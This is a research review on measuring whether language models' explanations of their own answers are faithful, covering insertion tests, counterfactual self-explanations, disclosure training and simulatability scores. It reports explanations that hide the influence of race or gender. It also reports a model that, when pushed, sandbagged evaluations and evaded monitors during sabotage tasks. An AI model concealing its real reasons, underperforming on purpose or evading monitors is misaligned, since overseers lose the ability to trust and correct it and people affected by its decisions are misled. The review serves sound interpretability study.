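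The researchers trained a second model to find insertions that changed the answer, and also tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs. In the worst case, on a set of common-sense questions, they changed the answer to 67% of the questions. They found an explanation that left out the inserted text for 88% of those, or 59% of all the questions. The highest equivalent figures on two other datasets were 37% and 52%.

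Atanasova and colleagues warn that these are not overall rates of unfaithfulness, because they were searching for failures and a longer search could have found more. An insertion might also have changed the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the sentence, though they think this is rare. An explanation that mentions the insertion may still be wrong about everything else.

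Their other test gives the model its stated reasons as a new input. One model explained a "neither" answer by saying that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. The researchers then gave it "People are talking" and "They are having a chat" as the two sentences, and it judged that the first implied the second, so the stated reason was not sufficient for the original answer. On a dataset where the model picks which of two sentences defies common sense, up to 40% of explanations failed this test.

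### When an explanation mentions everything

A model could pass the insertion test perfectly by repeating its whole input as the explanation. That explanation would include every inserted word but wouldn't show which words affected the answer. Siegel and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a good test must also check whether explanations leave out words that had little effect.

They also objected to counting only changes of answer. An insertion that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can change the model's choice, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% may not, although its effect is much larger. They therefore measured the total shift in the model's probabilities:

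shift = ½ × Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

where P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after the insertion. If a loan model's probability of refusal falls from 70% to 20%, approval rises from 30% to 80%, and the shift is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. Their score, the Correlational Counterfactual Test, is the correlation across many insertions between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Repeating the whole input no longer earns a good score, because the mentions carry no information about the shifts.

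The researchers applied both tests to Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. These are the results for the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, when it answered first and explained afterwards:

| Task | Answer-changing insertions left out | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence implies another | 29% | 0.41 |
| Multiple-choice common-sense questions | 24% | 0.08 |
| Which sentence defies common sense | 70% | 0.17 |

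The multiple-choice explanations look the most faithful in the first column and the least faithful in the second. They were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not the words had any effect. The human-written examples in the prompt encouraged this style, so Siegel and colleagues caution that the examples can affect the score as much as the model does.

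The correlation also has a weakness, which Siegel and colleagues identified in 2025. Random insertions seldom change an answer, so mentioning insertions that didn't change it lowers the correlation much more than omitting insertions that did. Suppose 10 insertions change a model's answers and 1,000 don't. Brief explanations that mention 5 of the 10 and 50 of the 1,000 give a correlation of about 0.20 between mentions and changed answers. Fuller explanations that mention 9 of the 10 and 300 of the 1,000 give about 0.13. If the two kinds of insertion were equally common and the mention rates stayed the same, the correlations would be 0.50 and 0.61, so the fuller explanations would score higher.

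They therefore propose a score called F-AUROC, which uses explanations of several lengths from each model. For each length, they plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of uninfluential words mentioned. The score is the area under the outer boundary of these points. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 means that the mentions carry no information about which words were influential. The brief and fuller styles in the example together score about 0.85. The score doesn't change when influential insertions become rarer.

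The choice of denominator can distort simpler scores too. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) defines a version of the insertion test for models that also process images. A trial counts as a failure only if the answer changes and the explanation omits the planted factor, and the score is the share of all trials that are not failures. If only 2 of 100 insertions change the answer, a model that mentions the planted factor in neither case still scores 98%. The paper therefore also reports how often the explanation mentions the factor when the answer changes, which in this example is zero. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) also found, in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, that faithfulness measures can differ substantially in which of a model's explanations they rank best.

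### Larger models and hidden reasons

Siegel and colleagues' 2025 study covered 75 models from 13 families. Within each family, larger models tended to give more faithful explanations, and all the measures rose with accuracy on the underlying tasks. The largest models still gave some unfaithful explanations. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, was given a text about an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building. At first it gave a probability close to 100% that the text left open whether he was outdoors. When the researchers called the building "greyish", it gave a 94% probability that he was outdoors, and explained that sweeping the ground implies this.

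No person would have guessed that "greyish" mattered, and the model had no obvious incentive to conceal it. Siegel and colleagues stress that on ordinary common-sense tasks, a model that answers correctly can usually give reasons that are both convincing and true. But if people would disapprove of the true reason, training that rewards convincing explanations may discourage the model from giving it. They describe another team's study of eight leading models that made decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. The models' explanations omitted the influence of race, gender and religion, and of less expected factors such as fluency in Spanish and the formality of the applicant's writing.

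Chen and colleagues at Anthropic returned to planted hints in 2025 with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Their disclosure rate is the share of hint-influenced answers for which the chain of thought mentions the hint. Doi and colleagues cite this work among recent studies suggesting that reasoning models disclose such influences more faithfully than other models but still have room for improvement. Because the rate excludes cases where the hint had no effect, a model could raise it by mentioning every hint.

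In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that the chain of thought of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a person or program reading what the model writes is less able to detect misbehaviour. The model's technical documentation calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

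OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra was hiding reasoning in ordinary-looking text, so it infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

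Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitors. They show that Astra can omit important reasons, but not how often it does so when a user simply asks a question. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. The results are consistent with the finding that larger models disclose random insertions more faithfully, because a model has no incentive to omit a word like "greyish". But they make it risky to assume that larger models will also be more faithful about reasons they have been told to hide.

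### Asking a model for its own counterfactual

A model can explain its answer without giving reasons by rewriting the input into a version that it predicts it would answer differently. Researchers call this a self-generated counterfactual explanation. They test its validity by giving the rewritten input to the same model in a new conversation, where the earlier answer can't influence the new one.

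Minimality is harder to test, because the investigator has to know the nearest input that would have changed the answer. Mayne and colleagues made the set of possible inputs small enough to try them all. They built three datasets, each containing every combination of a few features, and described each combination in words. They then recorded each model's answer to every combination, which gave them the model's entire decision boundary.

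They measured distance by dividing the change in each feature by the feature's full range and averaging the results, so the two most distant inputs are 1 apart. The overshoot, which they call excess distance, is

distance to the model's counterfactual − distance to the nearest valid one

Suppose a model predicts a price below $1.5 million for a house with 3,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors, but a price above $1.5 million if the house had another 1,000 square feet. That larger house is the nearest counterfactual, at a distance of about 0.03. If the model's answer is instead the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is about 0.64. This answer is valid, but it is about 0.62 farther away than necessary.

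The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. When they simply asked for a counterfactual, every one that o3 gave was valid, but most went much too far:

| Prediction | Features | Combinations | o3's average overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Age, education | 1,920 | 0.16 |
| House price above $1.5 million | Area, bedrooms, bathrooms, floors | 1,600 | 0.42 |
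| Heart disease | Age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol | 1,936 | 0.50 |

When o3 had to change a house so that it would cost more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest possible house 46% of the time. People already expect a house that size to cost that much, so the answer gives them little idea of how large a house must be for the model to predict that price. Across all models and datasets, only about 3% of the counterfactuals made the smallest change that would alter the model's answer.

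The researchers then asked for the smallest change that would flip the model's answer and explained how they would measure its size. On the income data, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. The valid counterfactuals were now very close to the boundary, partly because a tiny edit can cross it only if the original input was already nearby. On average, o3 overshot the boundary by only 0.01 or 0.02. The models found a nearest counterfactual in 15% of cases on average, and no model did so in more than 32% on any dataset.

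The two kinds of failure would affect a loan applicant differently. For the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10, a model's explanation might be that it would have approved an income of 200 and no debt, which is true but doesn't help the applicant. Or the explanation might be that a debt of 9 would have been enough. If that is false, the applicant could pay off a thousand and still be refused.

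Mayne and colleagues looked for simpler causes of the failures. Changing the distance formula or the wording of the request made little difference in tests with Llama 3.3 70B. The model's decision boundary was also fairly stable. When they worded the income question in 50 ways, 91% of its invalid counterfactuals remained invalid under every wording. The four non-reasoning models had trouble with the distance formula, picking the nearest of four inputs only 58% to 72% of the time. However, o3 picked the nearest input every time and still failed at the main task.

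The models didn't seem to try to predict their own answers. The researchers read 30 chains of thought from a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. In these, the model compared candidate changes and calculated the distances correctly, but treated the decision boundary as that of another model it couldn't query. When the researchers told it to predict its own answer to each candidate, validity on the house data rose only from 21% to 23%, and the predictions they looked at were often wrong. A chain of thought may be an incomplete record of a model's reasoning, so the 30 examples alone can't rule out that the model tried to predict its answers. The small effect of the explicit instructions is better evidence that its ability to do so was weak.

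### Do larger models do better?

Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its counterfactuals, but Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues found a strong one in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026). They tested ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with about 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, or judged whether one sentence followed from another, and then made a small edit intended to change their own answer.

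The share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Larger models also made more of their edits in passages that people had marked as evidence for the answer.

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because they tested different models. Kalyvas and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the same family and included very small ones, which had a lot of room to improve. Mayne and colleagues' smallest model had 27 billion parameters, and their models already produced valid counterfactuals almost always when the change didn't have to be small. Their seven models also came from several developers, so differences in training could have obscured an effect of size.

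The tasks also require different knowledge. A model can often reverse the verdict on a film review by replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful". This takes knowledge of English and of how people judge reviews, which tends to increase with model size. Finding the smallest change in age that switches an income prediction requires information about the model itself, such as whether its answer switches at 31 or 34, that general knowledge doesn't provide.

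Only Mayne and colleagues knew the nearest counterfactual. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text an edit preserved, and they state that this doesn't rule out a smaller edit that would also have worked. For example, replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" changes only one word, but "passable" might have been enough. The results from Kalyvas and colleagues are therefore good evidence that larger models can change their own answers with small edits to a text, but only weak evidence that they can locate their decision boundaries.

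One of the other prompts asked the model to identify the key evidence for its answer and then edit that evidence. These edits preserved more of the original text and agreed better with the passages people had marked, but they changed fewer of the model's answers. Judging the explanations by their resemblance to human reasoning would therefore have favored the prompt that made them less faithful.

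### Training on constructed explanations

If ordinary training doesn't reward accurate self-explanation, developers could add training that does. This is difficult because the correct explanations aren't fixed. A word that changes one model's answer may have no effect on another's, and the reasons for a model's answers may change during training.

Doi and colleagues made an approximate answer key for explanations by two language models, Tulu-2 7B and 13B. They blanked out each word of a text in turn and measured its influence as the drop in the model's confidence, much as the comprehensiveness score does for a highlighted passage. If a model is 95% sure that "I hate waking up early" is negative, but only 55% sure without "hate", the word's influence is 0.40. They then turned the most influential word into three styles of explanation. One names the word ("hate"), another repeats the sentence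 with the word blanked out, and a counterfactual replaces the word, as in "I love waking up early". For each style and task, they trained the models on about 50,000 of these explanations, mixed with examples from the models' original training.

To score an explanation, they edited the text accordingly and checked whether the model's answer changed. These are the shares that passed for the larger model, before and after training:

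| Style of explanation | Sentiment of short posts | Whether one sentence implies another | Topic of news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14% → 26% | 18% → 30% | 19% → 28% |
| Blank out the word | 11% → 20% | 32% → 31% | 15% → 27% |
| Replace the word | 30% → 60% | 24% → 19% | 5% → 42% |

The explanations improved in most of the nine settings but became slightly worse in two. Training the models on correct answers without explanations usually produced little or no improvement. Even after training on explanations, most explanations in most settings failed the check. This is partly because one word is often too little to change an answer. On the sentiment task, only 30% to 44% of the constructed explanations passed the check.

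Training a model on one style of explanation also improved its explanations in other styles. A model trained only to name influential words became better at blanking them out and at writing counterfactuals, even though a counterfactual is a whole sentence that supports the opposite answer. The improvements carried over less to new tasks, and mostly when the model named words. Training on sentiment raised the word-naming score by 7 percentage points for sentence pairs and 4 for news topics.

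Doi and colleagues considered whether the models had only learned a trick for scoring well on the test. The models picked out words that suited the task, including many negations and emotional words for sentiment, and names such as "Iraq" and "Google" for news. But the researchers blanked out words both to build the training examples and to score two of the three styles, so some of the improvement may reflect how the models respond to texts with gaps. Other deletion tests have the same weakness.

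### Rewarding disclosure

Cheah and colleagues trained models directly on planted factors using reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several responses and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. An explanation received a reward of 1 if it mentioned a planted factor that had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. They balanced the data so that half of the factors had changed the answer, which meant that a model that always or never mentioned the factor would average only 0.5.

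The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on two datasets, with either random words or users' opinions, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", as the planted factors. For random words, the correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. The researchers report higher scores for users' opinions, 0.66 and 0.61, but the paper's text gives the same two figures for a different training method, so they need confirmation.

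That other method taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a planted factor had changed their answer. They became fairly good at it, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.55 for random words. But when asked to explain an answer, the models still didn't mention the factors they could identify. So a model can have usable information about its own behaviour and leave it out of its explanations unless training also rewards disclosure.

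Training the models to disclose what influenced their answers also worked on new datasets, but much less well for other kinds of factors. After training on random words, Llama reached a correlation of only 0.18 on users' opinions. Training on opinions didn't help it with random words, and Qwen didn't show the same transfer in either direction. So a developer who wanted a model to disclose the influence of race on loan decisions couldn't safely rely on training with random adverbs.

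Cheah and colleagues looked for signs that the models were exploiting the reward. The explanations became shorter, especially when the models omitted the factor, but they didn't copy more of the prompt. A larger uncertainty is that the researchers labelled which factors were influential before training and didn't update the labels. A trained model's answers may have drifted towards the old labels, which would raise the score without making its explanations more honest. The researchers didn't measure such drift or check whether the models had become less accurate at the tasks.

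Siegel and colleagues had already warned in 2025 about using such scores as training targets. A model could learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs, because those are the words that researchers insert. It could also learn to disclose all its reasons except those its raters would disapprove of, and a test built from harmless words would not detect this.

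## Predicting the model from its explanation

A planted-factor test checks whether an explanation mentions one thing that researchers put into the input. A broader test, which researchers call simulatability, is to give the explanation to an observer and see how well they can predict the model's outputs on other inputs. To pass, an explanation has to be interpretable enough for the observer to use, and it has to carry information about cases other than the one it explains.

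"Your debt was too high" would score low as an explanation of the loan model because it contains too little information about other applicants. A full list of a neural network's weights would also score low, because observers couldn't use it. A low score therefore doesn't show whether an explanation was too hard to understand or contained too little information.

### Tests with people

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed tests of this kind in 2017. Hase and Bansal pointed out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) that people could pass the early versions for the wrong reasons. A LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability, so anyone who sees the explanation for the test input can read off the answer. If the model is usually right, people can do well by solving the task themselves. And if people are allowed to skip inputs, a method that covers very few cases can look better than it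 is.

Hase and Bansal had participants make predictions before and after they saw explanations, and kept the explained inputs separate from the test inputs. The model was wrong on half of the test inputs, and participants had to answer every question. In the forward simulation test, they predicted the model's outputs for new inputs. In the counterfactual simulation test, they saw an input with the model's output and predicted its output for an altered copy of that input.

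The researchers collected more than 2,100 predictions from 32 students about two neural networks, one that judged film reviews and one that predicted incomes. Of five explanation methods, LIME raised the students' accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income data, and a method that compares the input with a typical past case raised it by almost 10 points on altered inputs. No other gain was statistically significant. With twenty comparisons, one significant result would be expected by chance even if no method worked. The margins of error were around 10 points, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Students' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it helped them.

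To predict a model's output on a new input, an observer needs an explanation that covers that input. In one failure, a network had judged a review of "a bittersweet film" positive, and a method called Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as a condition that made this output very likely. The review was then altered, with "teary" replacing "bittersweet" among other changes, and the network switched to negative. The explanation covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it didn't help predict the switch. A sufficient reason also covers only inputs that meet its conditions.

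### Precision and generality

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues adapted counterfactual simulation to language models that explain themselves. An observer reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and forms expectations about the model. For each new question, the observer either expects a particular answer or concludes that the explanation gives no basis for one. Precision is the share of the observer's expectations that turn out to be correct. Generality measures how varied the questions are on which the observer has an expectation:

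generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of these questions

"We refuse people who earn 40, owe 10 and have worked for two years" is perfectly precise about the loan model but has almost no generality. "We refuse everyone" applies to all applicants but is often wrong.

Precision is harder to define when the model writes free text, because nobody can predict a whole paragraph word for word. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues let the observer predict a set of possible outputs and count the prediction as correct if the set contains the actual output. The set must be much smaller than the set of all possible outputs, or an observer could succeed by including everything.

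Neither measure includes a comparison with observers who had no explanation. A precision of 90% is unimpressive if people would have predicted 90% of the answers without the explanation.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added that comparison. Their measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), uses language models as the observers, which they call predictors. The procedure has four steps:

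1. The model under study answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar question, the counterfactual.
3. A predictor sees both questions and the model's answer to the first, and predicts its answer to the second. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The model answers the second question, and the researchers check both predictions.

They repeat this over many pairs of questions and calculate

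NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The denominator is the largest possible improvement, so NSG is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanations remove. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, errors per 100 predictions fall from 30 to 21, and NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. If accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.93, errors fall from 10 to 7, and NSG is 0.03 / 0.10, which is also 0.30. A score of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score means they made predictions worse.

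High starting accuracy makes the NSG less stable. One more correct prediction in 100 raises it by 0.03 in the first case but by 0.10 in the second.

The result also depends on which counterfactuals the researchers choose. Mayne and colleagues object to inserting random words, which often produces odd or irrelevant questions, and to changing one feature at a time, which can't show how features combine. They instead took counterfactuals from existing datasets, each describing a real or realistic case that differed from the original in at most two features.

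### How much the explanations helped

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models in this way in January 2026, including leading ones at the time. They used 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets concern heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, employees who leave their jobs and customers' responses to bank marketing. The seventh, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one group or another. The accuracies below are averages over five predictors.

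| Model | Accuracy without explanation | With explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

All 18 models had a positive NSG, from 11.0% to 36.5%. NSG increased with model size mainly among the small models. It rose with every increase in size in the Qwen 3 family, while in the Gemma 3 family it roughly doubled between 1 and 4 billion parameters and then levelled off. The commercial models showed no clear trend, and letting a model reason for longer made little difference. For the Qwen models, an explanation of about 135 words was more useful to predictors than the full chain of thought, which averaged 722 words.

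These results are compatible with the earlier finding that models can rarely locate their own decision boundaries. The datasets give ages and salaries in broad bands, so a predictor can benefit from learning that a feature matters without knowing the exact value at which the model's answer changes.

The averages hide large differences between subjects. NSG was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for Moral Machines, where some explanations made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B's NSG there was −30.4%, so predictors would have done better without its explanations.

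Some errors are unavoidable because a model may give different answers to the same question. To estimate how much this limits prediction, the researchers repeatedly asked two models the same questions. A predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were about 35%, so inconsistent answers account for only part of the shortfall.

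### When every predictor was wrong

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors make the wrong prediction after reading it. Across the ten models with a reported rate, it ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. The rate probably overstates how often explanations caused the errors, because the predictors might have been wrong without the explanation too, or the model might have given an unusual answer.

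In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into a barrier, killing the four men in the car, or swerve, killing four women who were crossing on a red signal. It chose to continue, explaining that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving and that a car should not deliberately hit pedestrians when there is an alternative. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that the women were in the car and the men were crossing, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Its stated principle applied equally to both dilemmas, but it followed the principle only when doing so spared the women. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

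Two models made the switch, which is striking, but each model answered each version only once, so it could be partly chance. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and gave her executive job as the main reason. It predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced woman who was otherwise identical. Its first explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both changed at once, we can't tell from this pair which of them mattered.

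In the income data, explanations were no more likely to mislead when race, sex or age changed, but they misled more often when education or occupation changed. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most failures in their tests came from difficulty describing how the models used relevant features, rather than from attempts to hide bias.

### Different observers and different questions

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used both people and language models as observers. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, and collected explanations written before and after the answer. The observers then predicted the model's answer to a follow-up question.

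On average, explanations raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker AI judge, by about 0.30 and the accuracy of GPT-4.1, a stronger one, by about 0.15. These are plain differences in accuracy, so they cannot be compared with NSG. The two kinds of explanation helped about equally.

Much of this gain came from the judges attempting more questions. They could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as an error. When the weaker judge saw GPT-4's step-by-step explanations and was tested on follow-up questions that GPT-4 had written, it attempted 91% of the questions instead of 57%, and its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%. But on the questions it attempted, accuracy rose only from 84% to 88%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to guess, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, roughly half the reported gain. Hase and Bansal had required an answer to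 every question to avoid this kind of distortion. A few other rows in Hong and Roth's results can't be right as printed, because the judge's overall accuracy exceeds the share of questions it attempted, so the averages are best read as approximate.

The gains also depended on how the researchers made the follow-up questions. They had language models write some of them, and made others by controlled edits:

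- replacing a key term, for example changing "car" to "sports car"
- making a quantity stronger or weaker, as in "all birds" and "some birds"
- adding a relevant fact
- changing an assumption, usually with an "if" clause

The stronger judge gained at most 0.035 from the explanations when the follow-up added a fact, because it already attempted about 95% of these questions without an explanation. It gained between 0.14 and 0.23 when the follow-up changed a quantity. A researcher could therefore make the same explanations look nearly useless or quite helpful by choosing different questions.

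People benefited much less. Hong and Roth recruited 28 student volunteers, who had to answer every question. After they saw GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 0.05, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Studies of satisfaction with explanations have similarly found that people understand a model less well than they think. Some participants changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer. The study was small, and everyone saw the explanations in the second round, so practice may have contributed to the changes.

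On the questions that people also answered, the AI judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. AI predictors can measure whether an explanation contains usable information, but they are a poor substitute for people in testing whether people can use it. The high NSG scores therefore don't show that humans could interpret the explanations.

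### General knowledge or self-knowledge

An explanation may help someone predict a model's answers without revealing anything about that particular model. For example, a doctor's account of the risk factors for heart disease might help someone predict the answers of any competent model.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that AI observers rely heavily on such knowledge. The observers had to predict how a classifier would label texts, such as which profession it would assign to a short biography. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so an observer that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, observers scored over 70% with only a description of the task and the names of the labels. They must therefore have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier.

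Explanations added little to these scores. In one test, the classifier had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One method described the classifier's concept of a dentist with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against that label. Observers were 71.2% accurate with either method.

Hiding the label names did not solve the problem. When Poché and colleagues replaced them with codes such as "Class_1", a fake explanation that revealed the name behind each code outperformed every real method. They tested only fairly small observers that did not reason at length, and they used a different procedure from NSG, so their results are a reason for caution about NSG but do not test it directly.

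Mayne and colleagues have two replies. First, NSG subtracts the accuracy that predictors achieve without an explanation, which removes the benefit of knowledge they already apply. Second, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The substitutes worked less well, which suggests that not just any sensible explanation would do.

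In one pair, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on her having been there for less than three years, while Claude's focused on her low pay and junior position. When the counterfactual gave her more education and more years at the company, GPT-5.2 changed its answer but Claude did not. All five predictors got each model's new answer right when they read that model's explanation, and wrong when they read the other's.

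The average difference was much smaller. This table gives the NSG for the three strongest models in each family:

| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Models' own explanations did better than substitutes written by other models in every family, and all the differences were statistically significant. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But the substitutes kept 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit did not depend on which model wrote the explanation.

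Part of that shared benefit may come from correcting a bias in the predictors. Without explanations, they predicted that the model would change its answer in 17% to 39% of the cases where it didn't. With explanations, that rate fell to 12% to 20%. Any argument for the original answer might make a predictor more likely to predict the same answer again. The two most accurate predictors, which had less of this bias, also gained less. Their results imply an NSG of a little under a quarter, compared with about a third for the other three.

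The choice of substitutes also limits the evidence for privileged knowledge. The other models were explaining their own answers and had not studied the model being predicted. An outsider who had seen hundreds of that model's answers might explain it as well as it explains itself. The experiment shows that a model's own explanation contains information missing from another model's reasons for the same answer, but it doesn't show that an outsider couldn't get that information.

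### Right predictions from a wrong account

Mayne and colleagues base their measure on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs. If that is true, an explanation that doesn't help is suspect, though one that does help may still be unfaithful.

Because the two guarantor programs always give the same decisions, a description of the wrong one would give perfect predictions and an NSG of 1. That may not matter to an applicant, but an explanation can also name the wrong feature and still score well. Suppose a lender's network refuses people because of their postcode, but its explanation cites low income. If the two features lead to the same decision for 95 of 100 similar applicants, an observer who believes the explanation predicts those 95 correctly. If observers without it predict 70 correctly, the NSG is 25 / 30, or 0.83.

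The other five applicants would expose the false reason, but real data contain few people like them. Researchers could invent more, though some might make no sense. When Mayne and colleagues tried one earlier method, it generated a record of a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. Real cases avoid such contradictions, but they preserve the correlations that can make a false reason look true.

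The score can also be unfair in the other direction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2's explanation was that the two outcomes were equivalent and its choice was arbitrary. If so, the explanation was faithful but could not help anyone predict the next choice. To check it, the researchers would have had to ask the same question many times and see whether the answers varied.

Hong and Roth present simulatability as a measure of usefulness. They do not claim that the explanations in their study are faithful, and they note that an explanation can improve predictions even if the model produced it after the fact. Mayne and colleagues make the stronger claim that NSG measures faithfulness. Their evidence supports this to the extent that faithfulness means giving the right factors for nearby decisions, but it does not establish that the model reached those decisions by the steps it describes.

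### Inputs outside the test

A good score applies only to the kind of inputs the researchers tried. For Qwen 3 32B, NSG fell steadily as Mayne and colleagues allowed counterfactuals to differ from the original in up to one, three and then five features. The drop is reasonable for an explanation of a single answer, but it means a user can't safely extend the explanation to very different cases. The bound on attribution methods is similar, since it also concerned what happens in the region the user is asking about.

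NSG is also an average, so it offers little assurance where a single misleading explanation could do serious harm. The main results cover only questions with two possible answers, and Mayne and colleagues regard free text as an open problem.

Most of Mayne and colleagues' tests gave the models no obvious incentive to misreport how they decided. The researchers also tried questions about social stereotypes, such as whether a professor or a truck driver is incompetent. NSG was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, close to the low average for Moral Machines. Models may misreport how they decided more often on such subjects, or their answers may be harder to predict. The researchers leave open whether models that explain themselves well on ordinary questions would still do so when they had an incentive to misreport.

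## Whether an explanation can be both interpretable and complete

Explanations do well on simulatability tests when they are both usable and informative, but those tested so far have not corrected most of the observers' errors. Gilpin and colleagues give a general reason to expect this. They argue that it is hard to make an explanation both interpretable and complete, because people struggle to follow the most accurate explanations, and the easiest ones often don't help them predict anything.

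### The argument for a trade-off

The argument for a trade-off between interpretability and completeness is that an accurate description of a complex system is long, while people understand only short descriptions in familiar terms. If so, adding detail makes an explanation more accurate but harder to follow. For example, a full list of a network's weights is accurate but unreadable. A salience map is easy to look at, but in an example from Rudin, the maps of one photograph for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same, so they don't explain why a network would choose either label.

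Some systems that look complicated can be described briefly. A neural network with thousands of weights might have learned to approve any applicant who has either a guarantor or both a high income and low debt. That rule describes all the network's decisions exactly, though it leaves out the internal steps.

Most possible rules have no short summary. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 2²⁰ possible loan applications, or about a million. A lender could approve or refuse each one, so there are 2 to the power of about a million possible rules. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions are shorter than 1,000 bits (roughly 125 characters of text), so only a tiny fraction of the rules can have one that short. But a trained network isn't a random rule, because it learned from data that contain patterns. Researchers have to find out for each network how far its behaviour can be summarised.

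Gilpin and colleagues want explanation methods to offer descriptions at several levels of detail. Evaluators would then judge a method along its whole curve, from its most interpretable description to its most complete one. Suppose two methods write rules that imitate a lender's network. These invented figures give the share of applications on which the rules and the network agree:

| Number of rules | Method A | Method B |
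|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 90% |
| 20 | 85% | 97% |

An evaluator who tested only single rules would prefer method A, and so might an applicant who wants a one-sentence explanation. A regulator with time to read 20 rules would be better off with method B. Proxy models such as LIME suit this comparison because evaluators can measure both their size and how closely they agree with the original model. But the number of rules is only a rough guide to interpretability, because a new concept can slow readers down more than an extra rule.

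### Whether accuracy needs a complicated model

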